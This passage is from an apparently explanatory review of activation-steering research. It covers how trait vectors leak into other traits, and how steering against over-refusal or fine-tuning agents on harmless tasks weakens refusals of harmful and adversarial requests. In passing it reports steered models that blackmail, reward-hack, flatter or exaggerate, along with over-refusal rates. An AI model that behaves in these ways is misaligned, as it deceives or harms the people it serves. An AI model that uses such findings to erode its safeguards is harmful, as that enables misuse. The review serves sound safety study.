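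To build the vectors, the researchers had Llama-3.1-8B write short first-person statements as someone with a trait and as someone without it, such as "I like to see the best in others" for agreeableness. They kept 500 of each kind, presented each statement to the model as its own answer to "Tell me about yourself", and recorded the activations. Each vector was the difference between the mean activations for the two kinds of statement. The tests described everyday situations and asked what the model would do. At the best settings, the vectors had large effects. For example, they could move Qwen3-8B's extraversion score from one end of the 1-to-5 scale to the other.

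They ran each vector at ten strengths, from zero to the strongest that still worked well, and scored all five traits each time. They did this both towards and away from each trait. For target trait i and another trait j, they calculated the correlation between the two scores as steering increased, and averaged the results for the two directions:

Mᵢⱼ = (rᵢⱼ↑ + rᵢⱼ↓) / 2

This gives a matrix with five rows and five columns. Leaving out the diagonal, where a trait meets itself, λ is the average size of the other entries:

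λ = (1/5) Σᵢ [ (1/4) Σⱼ≠ᵢ |Mᵢⱼ| ]

λ was 0.7 for gemma-3-12b and Qwen3-1.7B, 0.6 for gemma-3-27b and Qwen3-32B, and 0.4 for Qwen3-8B. Within the Qwen family it fell and then rose again with size, so larger models don't seem to keep the traits further apart.

Blas and colleagues describe λ as the average movement of the other traits per unit of movement in the target. But the formula uses correlations, which measure how consistently two scores move together, not how far they move. Suppose steering raises extraversion from 3 to 5 and openness from 3.00 to 3.04, both in even steps. The correlation is 1, although openness moved only 2% as far.

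The choice of data also pushes λ up. The calculation includes only scores that changed roughly in a straight line as steering increased, with the line explaining at least 75% of the variation. Any two scores in the same series that pass this test must have a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, however small the changes are. Among the traits that the researchers were not trying to steer, 44% of the series were excluded by this test, and these would include many of the weakest links.

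λ does have one real strength. If steering towards extraversion lowers conscientiousness, and steering away from extraversion lowers it too, the two correlations have opposite signs and largely cancel. General damage often looks like this, so averaging the two directions removes much of it. The λ values are therefore decent evidence that the traits are linked, but they don't tell a developer how large the side effects will be.

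### Do the links match those in people?

In people, the Big Five are not independent. According to one well-known account, the Big Two model, agreeable people tend to be conscientious and not very neurotic, and extraverted people tend to be open to experience. Blas and colleagues checked four of these relations in each of the 13 models:

| Pair of traits | Relation expected from people | Models that matched, out of 13 |
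|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness and conscientiousness | Rise together | 10 |
| Neuroticism and agreeableness | One rises as the other falls | 9 |
| Extraversion and openness | Rise together | 4 |
| Neuroticism and conscientiousness | One rises as the other falls | 1 |

That makes 24 matches out of 52, or 46%, and no model matched on all four. At least two models gave no usable result for the last pair. The researchers conclude that the models differ from the human pattern.

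The 46% match rate shows very little because it is unclear how many matches chance would produce. A match required four correlations to have the right sign, one for steering each of the two traits in each of two directions. By chance, about 3 of the 52 would match if the signs were random and independent, and 26 would match if the four signs always agreed with each other but were otherwise random. The real figure for chance is somewhere in between.

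The individual trait pairs are more informative. Agreeableness and conscientiousness matched the human pattern in 10 models, which would be fairly unusual even under the more generous estimate of chance, although models from the same family are not fully independent tests. Neuroticism and conscientiousness matched it in one model, which is hard to explain if the models had simply absorbed the structure of human personality. Steering reproduces part of the human pattern, and it best reproduces the link between two socially desirable traits.

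### An audit of 53 traits

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, studied many more traits in two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They covered the behaviour of therapists, primary-school teachers and AI agents, as well as general traits such as sarcasm and sycophancy. They raised the steering coefficient from 0 to 2.5, and a judge model scored how strongly each trait appeared on a scale from 0 to 100.

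The researchers called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and gained no more than 10 points with it. A trait was steerable if it started below 70 and gained at least 10 points. It was intractable if its score started low and barely changed, or if the researchers could not extract a usable vector for it.

| Kind of trait | Traits | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable |
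|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist | 17 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| General | 19 | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4 |
| Teacher | 8 | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| AI agent | 9 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

The general trait missing for gpt-oss-20b is "evil", because the model refused to write the examples needed to make a vector. A vector from a version that someone else had fine-tuned to be amoral also worked on the original model, raising its evil score to as much as 62.

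The traits that steering amplified most were largely undesirable. In Qwen3-8B, exaggeration rose by 42 points, rudeness by 41 and hallucination by 39. In gpt-oss-20b, exaggeration rose by 46, excessive validation by 35 and sycophancy by 33. Traits such as patience, trustworthiness and resourcefulness hardly changed. A psychologist who had not seen the results judged 10 of the 17 therapist traits undesirable, and none of those 10 was natural in either model.

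Steering gpt-oss-20b towards empathy lowered its empathy score by 8 points, while steering it towards excessive validation worked very well. This may worry a developer who wants a warmer model, but part of the contrast follows from the definitions. A trait counts as natural only if its score starts at 70 or above, so it can gain at most 30 points. *PERSONA* (2026) found a similar ceiling for traits that training had already encouraged, such as dependability.

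Some scores fell, which a ceiling can't explain. When Zeng and colleagues steered gpt-oss-20b towards humour, its humour score dropped by 27 points. The steering may have damaged the text, or the vector may have captured something other than humour. Testing random vectors of the same length would have helped to tell these explanations apart, but the researchers didn't do this. They also used gpt-oss-20b to judge its own responses.

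### Adding two traits at once

In their audit, Zeng and colleagues tested whether two traits can be strengthened together. For each of the 171 pairs of the 19 general traits, they added both vectors to Qwen3-8B at full strength. They didn't measure how each vector affected the other 52 traits, so the audit provides little direct evidence about side effects.

In 64 pairs, the model clearly showed both traits. In 67, one trait dominated and the other scored well below its score alone. In the remaining 40, both scores fell by more than 20 points, and all of these pairs combined two steerable traits. When a steerable trait was paired with a natural one, the steerable trait sometimes weakened.

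The researchers read this as a sign that a model's default traits act as anchors. That may be right, but only three of the 19 traits were defaults for Qwen3-8B, so the 51 pairs with an anchor involve only the same three anchors.

It is also odd that anger and evil collapsed as a pair, as did evil and sarcasm, because these traits would reinforce each other in a human villain. Excessive force is a better explanation than a clash of personality. The more closely two vectors align, the longer their sum. The vectors in the collapsing pairs were the most alike, with an average cosine similarity of 0.24 (0 means at right angles, 1 means the same direction), so if both vectors are equally long, their sum is 1.57 times the length of either. For the pairs with one dominant trait, the average similarity was −0.02, which gives a sum 1.40 times as long. The difference is modest, but every vector was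 already at its maximum coefficient.

This is probably only part of the explanation, because pairs with a natural trait also received two vectors at full strength and collapsed less, though their vectors may have been shorter. Repeating the experiment at half strength would show whether the traits or the strength of the steering causes the collapses.

### Human psychology or mixed texts?

All these links might reflect human tendencies that the model picked up from human writing, such as cutting corners when desperate or flattering people when affectionate. Anthropic favours an explanation of this kind. It found that the emotion vectors come largely from pretraining, and that later training changes how strongly they activate.

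The simpler explanation is that the texts used to make the vectors mix traits, as in the earlier example, where warm texts also contained more agreement. A story about a desperate character is likely to include a desperate act, such as theft or a lie, so the "desperate" vector may partly represent dishonesty even if the model represents the two separately.

Personality descriptions can also mix traits. Blas and colleagues compared their vectors with written prompts from earlier work. The prompts for low openness and low extraversion both describe someone who dislikes being the centre of attention and prefers to stay in the background. The vectors came from statements that a model generated while playing, for example, a neurotic person, with no instruction to keep the other four traits constant. The researchers also scored their steering runs with classifiers trained on those statements. If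 the agreeable statements also sounded conscientious, both the vector and the score would link agreeableness with conscientiousness.

Mixed texts can't explain everything, though. All 13 models received the same statements, yet extraversion and openness followed the human pattern in only four. Some of that variation may be noise, but the rest must come from differences between the models.

The psychological explanation also fits some of the results poorly. Steering Claude towards "calm" reduced blackmail, but steering it away from "nervous" increased it, even though calming people down and making them less nervous are nearly the same thing. Anthropic suggests that less nervousness removed the model's hesitation. That is a reasonable guess, but the result gives little support to the psychological explanation, which could have fit the opposite result just as easily. If nervousness had increased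 blackmail, one could have said that anxious people act rashly.

*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) compares the Claude study with research on human emotion and finds only a partial resemblance. Claude's emotion vectors are consistent and distinct, whereas the neural signatures of human emotions vary. Human emotions also reorganise attention, motivation and the speed of decisions. The paper finds no equivalent in Claude, where the vectors mainly alter the output. Claude may still have learned its links between emotions and behaviour from people, but these differences are a reason not to predict side effects by asking how a person in the same mood would act.

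Some effects may depend simply on word choice. In experiments on Llama and Qwen models, steering along two scales, from unpleasant to pleasant and from calm to excited, controlled both refusal and sycophancy. The proposed reason is that words used for refusing and complying differ in emotional tone, so a vector that promotes pleasant words also promotes the words that begin a compliant answer. Emotion vectors do affect individual words. *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, an independent attempt to repeat the extraction, tests each vector by checking whether the emotion's name is among the 20 words the vector promotes most. Word choice could explain why a model steered to be cheerful says yes more often, but it less naturally explains why a model writes a shortcut in code while its reasoning sounds composed.

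*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) reduced interference between the Big Five traits by training their steering vectors one after another, each taking account of the ones before it. This suggests that some of the links between traits come from how researchers build the vectors.

The two explanations also overlap. *PERSONA* attributes some links between traits to associations in the model's training data. If people usually portray agreeable characters as conscientious, a model trained on their writing will learn the association and reproduce it when asked to write examples of agreeableness. The contrast texts would then mix the two traits because the model had learned a human pattern, or at least a human stereotype.

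To test whether the link between desperation and reward hacking comes from the model or from the stories used to build the "desperate" vector, researchers could rebuild the vector from stories about people who are desperate but scrupulously honest, contrasted with stories about calm people who cheat. If the new vector still increased reward hacking, the link would be in the model; otherwise, the original stories would be the more likely source. For personality traits, researchers could use fictional characters with known trait scores. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) generated 406 characters with scores on all five traits, so a researcher could select a set in which agreeable characters are no more conscientious than the rest. Their directions detected traits well, but how well they steered the model depended on the context. If such vectors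 showed no link between traits, the result would therefore be hard to interpret unless the target trait had clearly changed.

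## Reducing refusals and training agents: effects on harmful requests

Developers also adjust how readily a model refuses. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but the model often also refuses harmless ones that sound alarming, such as a question about making a realistic prop knife for a play. This over-refusal makes the model less useful. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Navita Goyal and Hal Daumé III tested four small models on two sets of harmless requests that sound alarming. The models refused 16% to 37% of one set and 36% to 65% of the harder one.

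SteeringSafety measured what happens when researchers steer against refusal in general. Goyal and Daumé wanted to remove only the mistaken refusals.

### Efficacy, specificity and robustness

They compared five steering methods, the simplest of which is difference in means. A linear probe takes its direction from a classifier trained to tell good responses from bad ones. Supervised steering vectors are trained directly to make good responses more probable, and ReFT-r1 combines this training with probing. Partial orthogonalisation finds one direction for mistaken refusals and another for justified ones, reduces the overlap between them, and removes the resulting direction from the model's activations.

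The researchers used 256 training examples and chose settings to maximise the number of harmless requests the model answered and minimise the number of harmful ones. In the main experiment, all five methods also included some protection for justified refusals, usually extra examples of the model refusing harmful requests.

They then ran three kinds of test. Efficacy is whether the model answers more of the harmless requests it used to refuse. Specificity is whether it keeps its other behaviour, including its general ability and its refusals of plainly harmful requests. Robustness is whether those refusals survive adversarial prompts, which add text written to get round a model's safeguards. (Goyal and Daumé class robustness as a form of specificity.)

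The table gives the results for difference in means, before and after steering, in per cent:

| Test | Llama-8B | Qwen-7B | Llama-3B | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests answered | 84 → 92 | 84 → 94 | 68 → 100 | 63 → 81 |
| Harder harmless requests answered | 43 → 58 | 52 → 86 | 64 → 95 | 35 → 54 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 55 → 48 | 62 → 59 | 49 → 50 | 29 → 29 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 45 → 50 | 19 → 18 | 31 → 32 | 0 → 0 |
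| Safe responses to plainly harmful requests | 97 → 93 | 88 → 86 | 95 → 87 | 92 → 96 |
| Safe responses to adversarial prompts | 55 → 27 | 60 → 44 | 92 → 77 | 60 → 44 |

Steering did well on efficacy and fairly well on specificity. Across all five methods, safe responses to plainly harmful requests fell by at most 10 percentage points, and only the supervised vector on Qwen significantly reduced general ability. But safety under adversarial prompts fell in all 20 combinations of model and method, by 5 to 30 points. With partial orthogonalisation, for example, Llama-8B answered every request in the harder harmless set. Its rate of safe responses fell only from 97% to 94% on plainly harmful requests, but from 55% to 30% under adversarial prompts.

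A developer who tested only efficacy and specificity would have approved most of these vectors and released a model that was easier to misuse. The extra examples of justified refusals didn't help much. Without them, the losses under adversarial prompts ranged from 9 to 32 points.

Steering for other harmless aims, such as following a format, being truthful or reasoning better, has also weakened refusal, according to *Steering Externalities*.

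### Why plainly harmful requests are a weak test

A model can pass one safety test and fail the other. Suppose, for example, that a model rates how harmful each request looks, from 0 to 10, and refuses anything above 4. The prop-knife question scores 5, a harmful request in an adversarial prompt scores 6, and a plainly harmful request scores 9. If steering raises the cutoff to 7, the model still refuses the plainly harmful request, but it now answers both the prop-knife question and the adversarial request.

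A cutoff of 5.5 would get all three right. But if the model rates some harmless requests as more harmful than some adversarial ones, no cutoff can separate them. Goyal and Daumé found signs of this when they plotted the models' activations. Harmful requests in adversarial prompts lay much closer to harmless requests than plainly harmful ones did, so a vector that made the model more likely to answer harmless requests would probably make it more likely to answer the adversarial ones too. The plots compress thousands of dimensions into two, so they support this explanation but don't prove it. Conditional steering, which applies a vector only to certain requests, may have the same problem.

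### Training agents on harmless tasks

Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, even when the training data are harmless and the developer does not intend to make the model less safe. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using websites or running code.

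They fine-tuned models on harmless examples of either web navigation or programming. To measure success at web tasks, they used 165 jobs on five kinds of website, including a forum and an online shop. For programming, the agent had to write code to act in a simulated household. They also gave the agents harmful tasks in each setting and counted how many they completed and how many they refused. The table shows these rates before and after fine-tuning, in per cent:

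| Training | Model | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | Llama-3.1-8B | 2 → 22 | 24 → 62 | 32 → 8 |
| Web | GLM-4-9B | 5 → 17 | 27 → 54 | 3 → 5 |
| Web | Qwen2.5-7B | 3 → 7 | 14 → 57 | 3 → 13 |
| Code | Llama-3.1-8B | 72 → 72 | 43 → 66 | 15 → 3 |
| Code | GLM-4-9B | 23 → 73 | 63 → 72 | 14 → 1 |
| Code | Qwen2.5-7B | 70 → 85 | 58 → 86 | 6 → 3 |
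| Code | GPT-4o-mini | 41 → 70 | 30 → 42 | 40 → 37 |
| Code | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51 → 84 | 50 → 78 | 20 → 3 |

All eight agents completed a larger share of harmful tasks after training, with increases of 9 to 43 percentage points. Hahm and colleagues describe this as misalignment, but some of the increase came from greater skill. The original Qwen completed 9 of the 63 harmful web tasks, refused 2 and did neither with the other 52. After training it refused 8, but it also completed 36 because it had become better at using websites.

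Llama became both more skilled and less likely to refuse. On the web tasks, it completed 24 more harmful tasks and refused 15 fewer, so the drop in refusals can explain at most 15 of the 24. On the code tasks, its completion rate for harmful tasks rose by 23 percentage points, while its success at the harmless work of managing a simulated household didn't change. This makes greater skill a less likely cause, although managing a simulated household may not need the same skills as running harmful code.

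The exact rates are uncertain because the paper gives two sets of figures for the fine-tuned Llama web agent. In the main results, it completes 62% of the harmful tasks and refuses 8%, but elsewhere it completes 76% and refuses none. The increase in harmful completions is larger than this discrepancy, but small changes in the refusal rate are not.

### Restoring refusals without retraining

Hahm and colleagues' remedy, PING, starts each of the agent's responses with a short text that encourages it to refuse harmful tasks and carry out harmless ones. Another model writes five candidate texts per round for 20 rounds. The researchers score each candidate by how many harmless tasks the agent completes and how many harmful ones it refuses, then keep the one with the highest total.

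On average, PING raised refusals of harmful tasks by 68 percentage points for web agents and 45 for code agents, and lowered success on harmless tasks by only 1.8 points. It worked much better for some agents than for others. With PING, Llama refused 79% of harmful web tasks but only 36% of harmful code tasks. The researchers chose the web texts using tasks from the benchmark they later tested them on, so PING may work less well on other kinds of harm.

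The wording matters because a cruder version can also bring back over-refusal. When the researchers began every response with "I can't", the Llama web agent refused all the harmful tasks, but its success on harmless ones fell from 22% to 10%.

### One tendency, or a fragile safeguard?

There are two main explanations for why reducing over-refusal, or training on harmless tasks, makes models more willing to help with harm. One is that a model has a single tendency to comply, which affects its response to harmless and harmful requests alike. The other is that refusal is fragile, so almost any change to the model damages it. The explanations make different predictions:

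| Control | If compliance is one tendency | If refusal is merely fragile |
|---|---|---|
| Steer or train the model to comply *less* | It refuses more harmful requests | It refuses fewer |
| Also measure refusals of harmless requests | They rise and fall with refusals of harmful ones | They need not |
| Apply an equally large change that doesn't encourage compliance | Refusals stay about the same | Refusals fall about as much |

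Reversing the change gives the clearest evidence that damage alone is an unlikely explanation. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models towards traits with no obvious connection to refusal, such as openness and self-awareness. Depending on the trait and the model, compliance with harmful requests rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50.

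The effect depended largely on how closely the vector matched the model's refusal direction, the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests. With one kind of adversarial prompt, this similarity explained at least 85% of the variation in effect between vectors in five of the six models, but almost none in the smallest. In Ong and colleagues' broader test, similarity between vectors predicted side effects much less well. Li and colleagues also tested two vectors on harmless requests in the Qwen models. The vector that opposed the refusal direction reduced mistaken refusals and the one that matched it increased them sharply, as expected if a single tendency to refuse affects responses to both harmful and harmless requests.

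*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes an attempt to make Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini refuse more by amplifying a feature, a pattern in its activations, that was linked to refusal. The model refused more unsafe prompts, but refusals of safe ones rose disproportionately. Its accuracy also fell in every subject on MMLU, even though it refused none of the questions. Strengthening a single tendency to refuse could explain the extra refusals, but the lost accuracy looks like general damage to the model.

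Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Offset Learning* that fine-tuning models to answer harmless requests they had tended to refuse could also make them comply with harmful ones.

However, the tendency must be at least partly divisible. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, removed one learned direction from their steering vectors, which brought harmful compliance close to or below its unsteered level while largely keeping the intended effect.

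### Comparing different kinds of harmless data

If any change damages refusal, the choice of harmless training data should matter little. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this on a large scale in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. In their main experiment, they fine-tuned seven chat models on five harmless datasets, three times each, always with 1,600 examples. Three of the datasets contained general instructions with helpful answers. The other two contained school mathematics problems and medical exam questions.

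Harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points in 54 of the 63 model versions trained on instructions, but in only 3 of the 42 trained on mathematics or medicine. Those three were all copies of OLMo-2-13B trained on mathematics. Learning to follow many kinds of instructions therefore seems to weaken refusal much more than learning to solve one kind of problem, which supports the idea of a general tendency to comply.

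This comparison has a weakness, because equal numbers of examples don't guarantee equally large changes. In the versions that lost refusals, activations at the end of a request had moved about 1.7 times as far as in the other versions. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports a substantial loss of safety in Llama-3.1-8B after training on the same mathematics problems, while Cao and colleagues found almost none in that model. Differences in how the researchers trained or tested the model might explain the conflicting results, but they show that mathematics data aren't reliably safe.

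The main evidence that refusal is fragile comes from *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026). After fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples, models that had refused almost all harmful requests complied with up to 85.7% of them. The same kind of fine-tuning did much less damage to a model's learned ability to answer science questions, reducing its accuracy by only about 10%.

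But the training data included Alpaca, one of the instruction datasets that Cao and colleagues used. Training on examples in which the user always gets an answer discourages refusal but not answering science questions, so a single tendency to comply would produce the same contrast. To separate the explanations, Guo and colleagues would have needed to train a similar amount on data that didn't reward compliance.

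Forgetting what is harmful, which Qi and colleagues had suggested as a cause, is a less likely explanation for the lost refusals. Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish harmful from harmless requests using the original model's activations. Applied to activations at the end of the request, it worked almost perfectly in all 138 fine-tuned versions they tested, including some that complied with most harmful requests. The distinction weakened only at the last token before the response, and most in the versions that had lost the most refusals. Cao and colleagues don't claim that this weakening caused the loss, but it would explain why PING can restore refusals without further training, and why Guo and colleagues could restore them with a few safety examples.

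### The controls still missing

*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) comes closer to a neutral control for agents, because it compares models trained on harmful agent data with models trained on harmless agent data. Both groups had similar losses on several safety tests and no loss on MMLU, so fine-tuning itself seems to have caused those losses. But the agents' harmful behaviour differed according to the data, and fine-tuning alone can't explain the difference. The tests with similar losses covered areas such as bias and truthfulness, which may not respond to training in the same way as refusal.

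For steering, the evidence favours a shared tendency to comply, because vectors can strengthen refusal as well as weaken it. But two results in Goyal and Daumé's experiment fit neither this explanation nor general damage to the model well. The supervised vector made Llama-8B answer fewer of the harder harmless requests, 22% instead of 43%, yet its safe responses to adversarial prompts also fell, from 55% to 36%. On Qwen, the same method cut the MMLU score from 62% to 33% but reduced safety under adversarial prompts by only 5 percentage points, the smallest loss of any method. A badly damaged model may also seem safer than it is, because nonsensical answers are rarely harmful. A random-vector control would show how much of the lost robustness comes from general damage.

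The most useful addition to Hahm and colleagues' agent experiment would be a second training set in which the agent completes suitable tasks and declines unsuitable ones, with the same websites and the same amount of text. If refusals survived that training, the original examples had probably taught the agents to comply with everything. If refusals still fell, the better explanation would be that refusals are fragile. The researchers would also need to test harmful tasks that the original model already had the skill to complete, to tell whether training had made the agent more willing or more capable.

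## Why one steering vector moves several behaviours

A steering vector built for openness can change how often a model refuses, because it points partly along the model's refusal direction. Developers can use this geometry to work out which side effects they can avoid by steering more gently.

### Vectors that point partly the same way

Let t be the direction for a target behaviour, say warmth, and s the direction for a side effect, say agreement, each scaled to length 1. Suppose the cosine between them, written t · s, is 0.4. Adding 5t moves the activation 5 units along t, and it also moves it along s by

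(5t) · s = 5 × 0.4 = 2 units

Steering for warmth has moved the activation towards agreement, even though nobody added s. How much this matters depends on how far apart candid and flattering texts usually lie along s in the model. A shift of 2 is minor if they lie 20 units apart, but it covers two thirds of the distance to flattery if they lie 3 units apart.

The typical cosine between two random directions in a space with d dimensions is about 1/√d, which is 0.016 for the 4,096 numbers in a Llama 3.1 8B activation. With that cosine, adding 5t would move the activation only 0.08 units along s. A cosine of 0.4 is therefore very unlikely to be an accident. Either the model represents the two behaviours in overlapping ways, or the texts that researchers used to build the vectors mixed them.

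### More features than dimensions

At most 4,096 directions in such a model can all be at right angles to one another, but text has far more features worth tracking. Models seem to store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

On a flat sheet of paper, three arrows from one point can't all be at right angles to each other. If they are spread evenly, each pair is 120° apart and has a cosine of −0.5, so moving 2 units along one arrow moves you back 1 unit along each of the others. But a space with 4,096 dimensions has room for more than a billion directions, if the model can still work with cosines of up to 0.1 between them.

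Overlaps between feature directions do little harm in ordinary use, because only a few features are active at once and later layers can filter out weak signals from the rest. Steering makes the overlaps matter more because it adds one direction at high strength to token after token. If the steering direction t has a cosine of 0.1 with another feature's direction s, adding 5t moves the activation half a unit along s, and there may be thousands of directions like s.

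Superposition explains many small overlaps better than it explains one large overlap between warmth and agreement. If the cosine between their directions is 0.4, the two probably have something in common. For example, each direction might combine a shared component for pleasing the listener with a separate component of its own. If these components are all at right angles, a cosine of 0.4 means that the shared one makes up 40% of each direction's squared length.

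### Examples that differ in more than one way

The overlap can also come entirely from the researchers' texts. Suppose a model keeps warmth and agreement perfectly separate. The first number of a two-number activation is 4 for warm responses and 0 for plain ones, and the second is 4 for responses that agree with the user and 0 for those that don't. Researchers collect ten responses of each tone:

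| Responses | Agree | Disagree | Mean activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 warm | 8 | 2 | (4, 3.2) |
| 10 plain | 3 | 7 | (0, 1.2) |

The difference in means is (4, 2), which has a cosine of 0.45 with the agreement direction. To remove the agreement component, the researchers need responses in both sets to agree with the user equally often. Adding more responses in the same proportions would not remove it. If eight of the ten plain responses had also agreed with the user, the vector would be (4, 0), even though most of the texts would contain agreement.

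Many researchers try to isolate one behaviour in a steering vector by pairing their examples. *Investigating bias representations in LLMs via activation* describes a vector built from stereotyped and anti-stereotyped prompts. Subtracting one from the other is meant to remove contextual noise and leave only the "bias" direction, but any other consistent difference between the paired texts also stays in the vector.

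Even with simple traits, it can be hard to find examples that differ only in the trait. As an example for formality, *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs a request for a professional email about quarterly performance with a request to text a friend about how the quarter went. These also differ in medium, audience and probably length. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) shows the same problem in image generation, where a vector for age also changes people's gender if most of the old people in the examples are men.

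A stricter approach uses the same question twice and changes only the answer token, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) does with multiple-choice questions. But the answers can also follow a pattern. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines vectors that contrast a model's successes with its failures at judging whether one statement follows from another. If most failures involve one answer label, the vector mainly captures a preference for the other label, and can raise the score without improving the reasoning. Using principal component analysis instead of the difference in means to compute the vector did not help.

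*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* measured how much a confound harms steering by creating one on purpose. The researchers built vectors for ten concepts from examples with a natural mix of topics, then from the same number of examples with about 90% from one group of topics. With the skewed set, a vector based on mean activations had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, so topic made up 72% of its squared length. Its score for expressing the concept in fluent, relevant text was 0.306, down from 0.565 with the natural mix. Subtracting the topic direction from the vector raised the score to 0.583, which is good evidence that the topic had caused the loss.

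Few real datasets are that skewed. But the test shows why a large cosine between two steering vectors is weak evidence about the model until someone has checked the texts used to compute them.

### Treating behaviours as subspaces

A single direction may also be too simple to describe a behaviour. In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) instead used subspaces, each containing all combinations of two directions. They studied six models with 7 to 70 billion weights.

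The behaviours they studied are narrower than most in this field. They compared refusals of five kinds of request and, separately, sycophancy on five kinds of subject. For each kind of request, they used GPT-4 and Gemini to generate 100 prompts. They gave the model each prompt twice, once with an instruction to comply and once with an instruction to follow safety policies strictly, and subtracted one activation from the other. They used the two directions along which these differences varied most as the subspace for that kind of refusal.

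To look for side effects, the researchers removed one subspace from the model's activations:

h′ = h − BBᵀh

where the two columns of B are the subspace's directions. They then measured the change in log P(refuse) − log P(comply) on prompts they had held back. A change of −1 divides the odds of refusing by about 2.7. These are the results for one layer of Gemma-2-9B:

| Subspace removed | Harmful requests | Copyright | Deceptive | Sexual | Against policy |
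|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against policy | −6.71 | −8.73 | −7.82 | −7.78 | −8.17 |
| Deceptive | −6.99 | −7.25 | −7.86 | −7.55 | −7.86 |
| Copyright | +2.85 | +3.84 | +3.12 | +3.19 | +3.44 |
| Sexual | +1.31 | +0.31 | +1.03 | +0.98 | +0.70 |
| Harmful | −0.47 | −0.23 | −0.31 | −0.34 | −0.21 |

Removing the "against policy" subspace cut the odds of refusing harmful requests by a factor of about 820, while removing the "harmful" subspace cut the odds of refusing against-policy requests by a factor of only 1.2. Sharma and colleagues conclude that some behaviours are upstream control points with widespread effects, while others are more isolated.

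The table also supports a simpler reading, in which the asymmetry comes from comparing a strong intervention with a weak one. Within each row, the five numbers are similar, and removing the "harmful" subspace barely affected refusals of harmful requests. Most of the removals seem to have changed one general decision about whether to refuse. That would be expected, because the removed subspaces still contained the directions that best tracked that decision. The researchers excluded those directions only when measuring how much the subspaces overlapped.

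Across the last 12 layers of the three smaller models, removing a subspace affected the other kinds of request 91% to 96% as much as the intended kind. Removing random subspaces had effects at least 147 times smaller, so removing just any two directions doesn't produce this result. Similarly, in the sycophancy tests, removing Gemma's subspace for opinions lowered its tendency to agree by 7.1 to 8.3 on every subject, but removing the one for science changed it by between −0.2 and +1.7.

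Which behaviours are "upstream" varies between models. The two removals that had such unequal effects in Gemma lowered refusals by similar amounts in Llama-3-8B (3.40 and 3.08). Removing the "sexual" subspace lowered every score by more than 16 in Mistral-7B but raised them slightly in Gemma.

### Why the effects can be one-sided

The overlap between two subspaces is the same in both directions, so it can't explain an asymmetry. It didn't predict the size of the effects well either. In the three smaller models, its correlation with effect size ranged from 0.16 to 0.43, so it accounted for 3% to 18% of the variation. Ong and colleagues also found a weak link between vector similarity and side effects.

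Sharma and colleagues propose that a second factor is how closely a subspace aligns with the directions for the model's final decision to refuse or comply. The evidence is mixed. Gemma's "deceptive" subspace was at least 75° from those directions, but removing it had some of the largest effects in the table. In several of the larger models, effects even tended to be stronger when the angle was wider.

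Steering one behaviour can change a second even when steering the second doesn't change the first, and this doesn't require a hierarchy of behaviours. Suppose a model's warmth depends only on the first number of its activation, while its agreement depends on the sum of the first and second. Researchers steer warmth by adding the vector (1, 0) and agreement by adding (0, 1). The first vector raises both behaviours by 1, while the second raises only agreement, even though the vectors are at right angles. To predict a side effect, researchers need to know which directions affect the other behaviour, and these may differ from the vector they would use to steer it.

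These experiments also differ from ordinary steering. The subspaces describe how the differences between activations vary around their average, while a standard steering vector is the average itself. And removing part of an activation, as the experiments do, may not have the opposite effect of adding a vector.

### When the score improves for the wrong reason

Fine-tuning a model can change what a steering vector does to it. In a 2025 workshop paper, *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, Raedler, Li and colleagues compared the effects of steering pretrained and fine-tuned models away from social stereotypes. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs. This difference did not show in the overall scores.

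An invented example shows how a score can do this. A model completes sentences with a stereotype, its opposite or something irrelevant, and researchers try to reduce the stereotypes in two versions of it:

| | Stereotype | Opposite | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Version A, steered | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Version B, steered | 50% | 40% | 10% |

If the score is the percentage of opposite answers, both versions improve from 30% to 40%. A common alternative is the percentage of relevant answers that are stereotypes. This falls from 62.5% to 50% in version A and to 55.6% in version B, so version B still seems less biased than before, although it produces just as many stereotypes. Reporting the percentages of stereotyped, opposite and irrelevant answers would reveal the problem.

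Raedler and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning makes activations more anisotropic, meaning that they vary mostly along a few directions. This could make steering less precise. If the variation filled only 25 dimensions, the earlier formula gives a typical cosine of about 1/√25 = 0.2 between two random directions within them, more than ten times the figure for 4,096 dimensions. This explanation is still a hypothesis, but developers nearly always steer fine-tuned models, so a vector's good results on the pretrained version are weak evidence that it will work as intended on the fine-tuned one.

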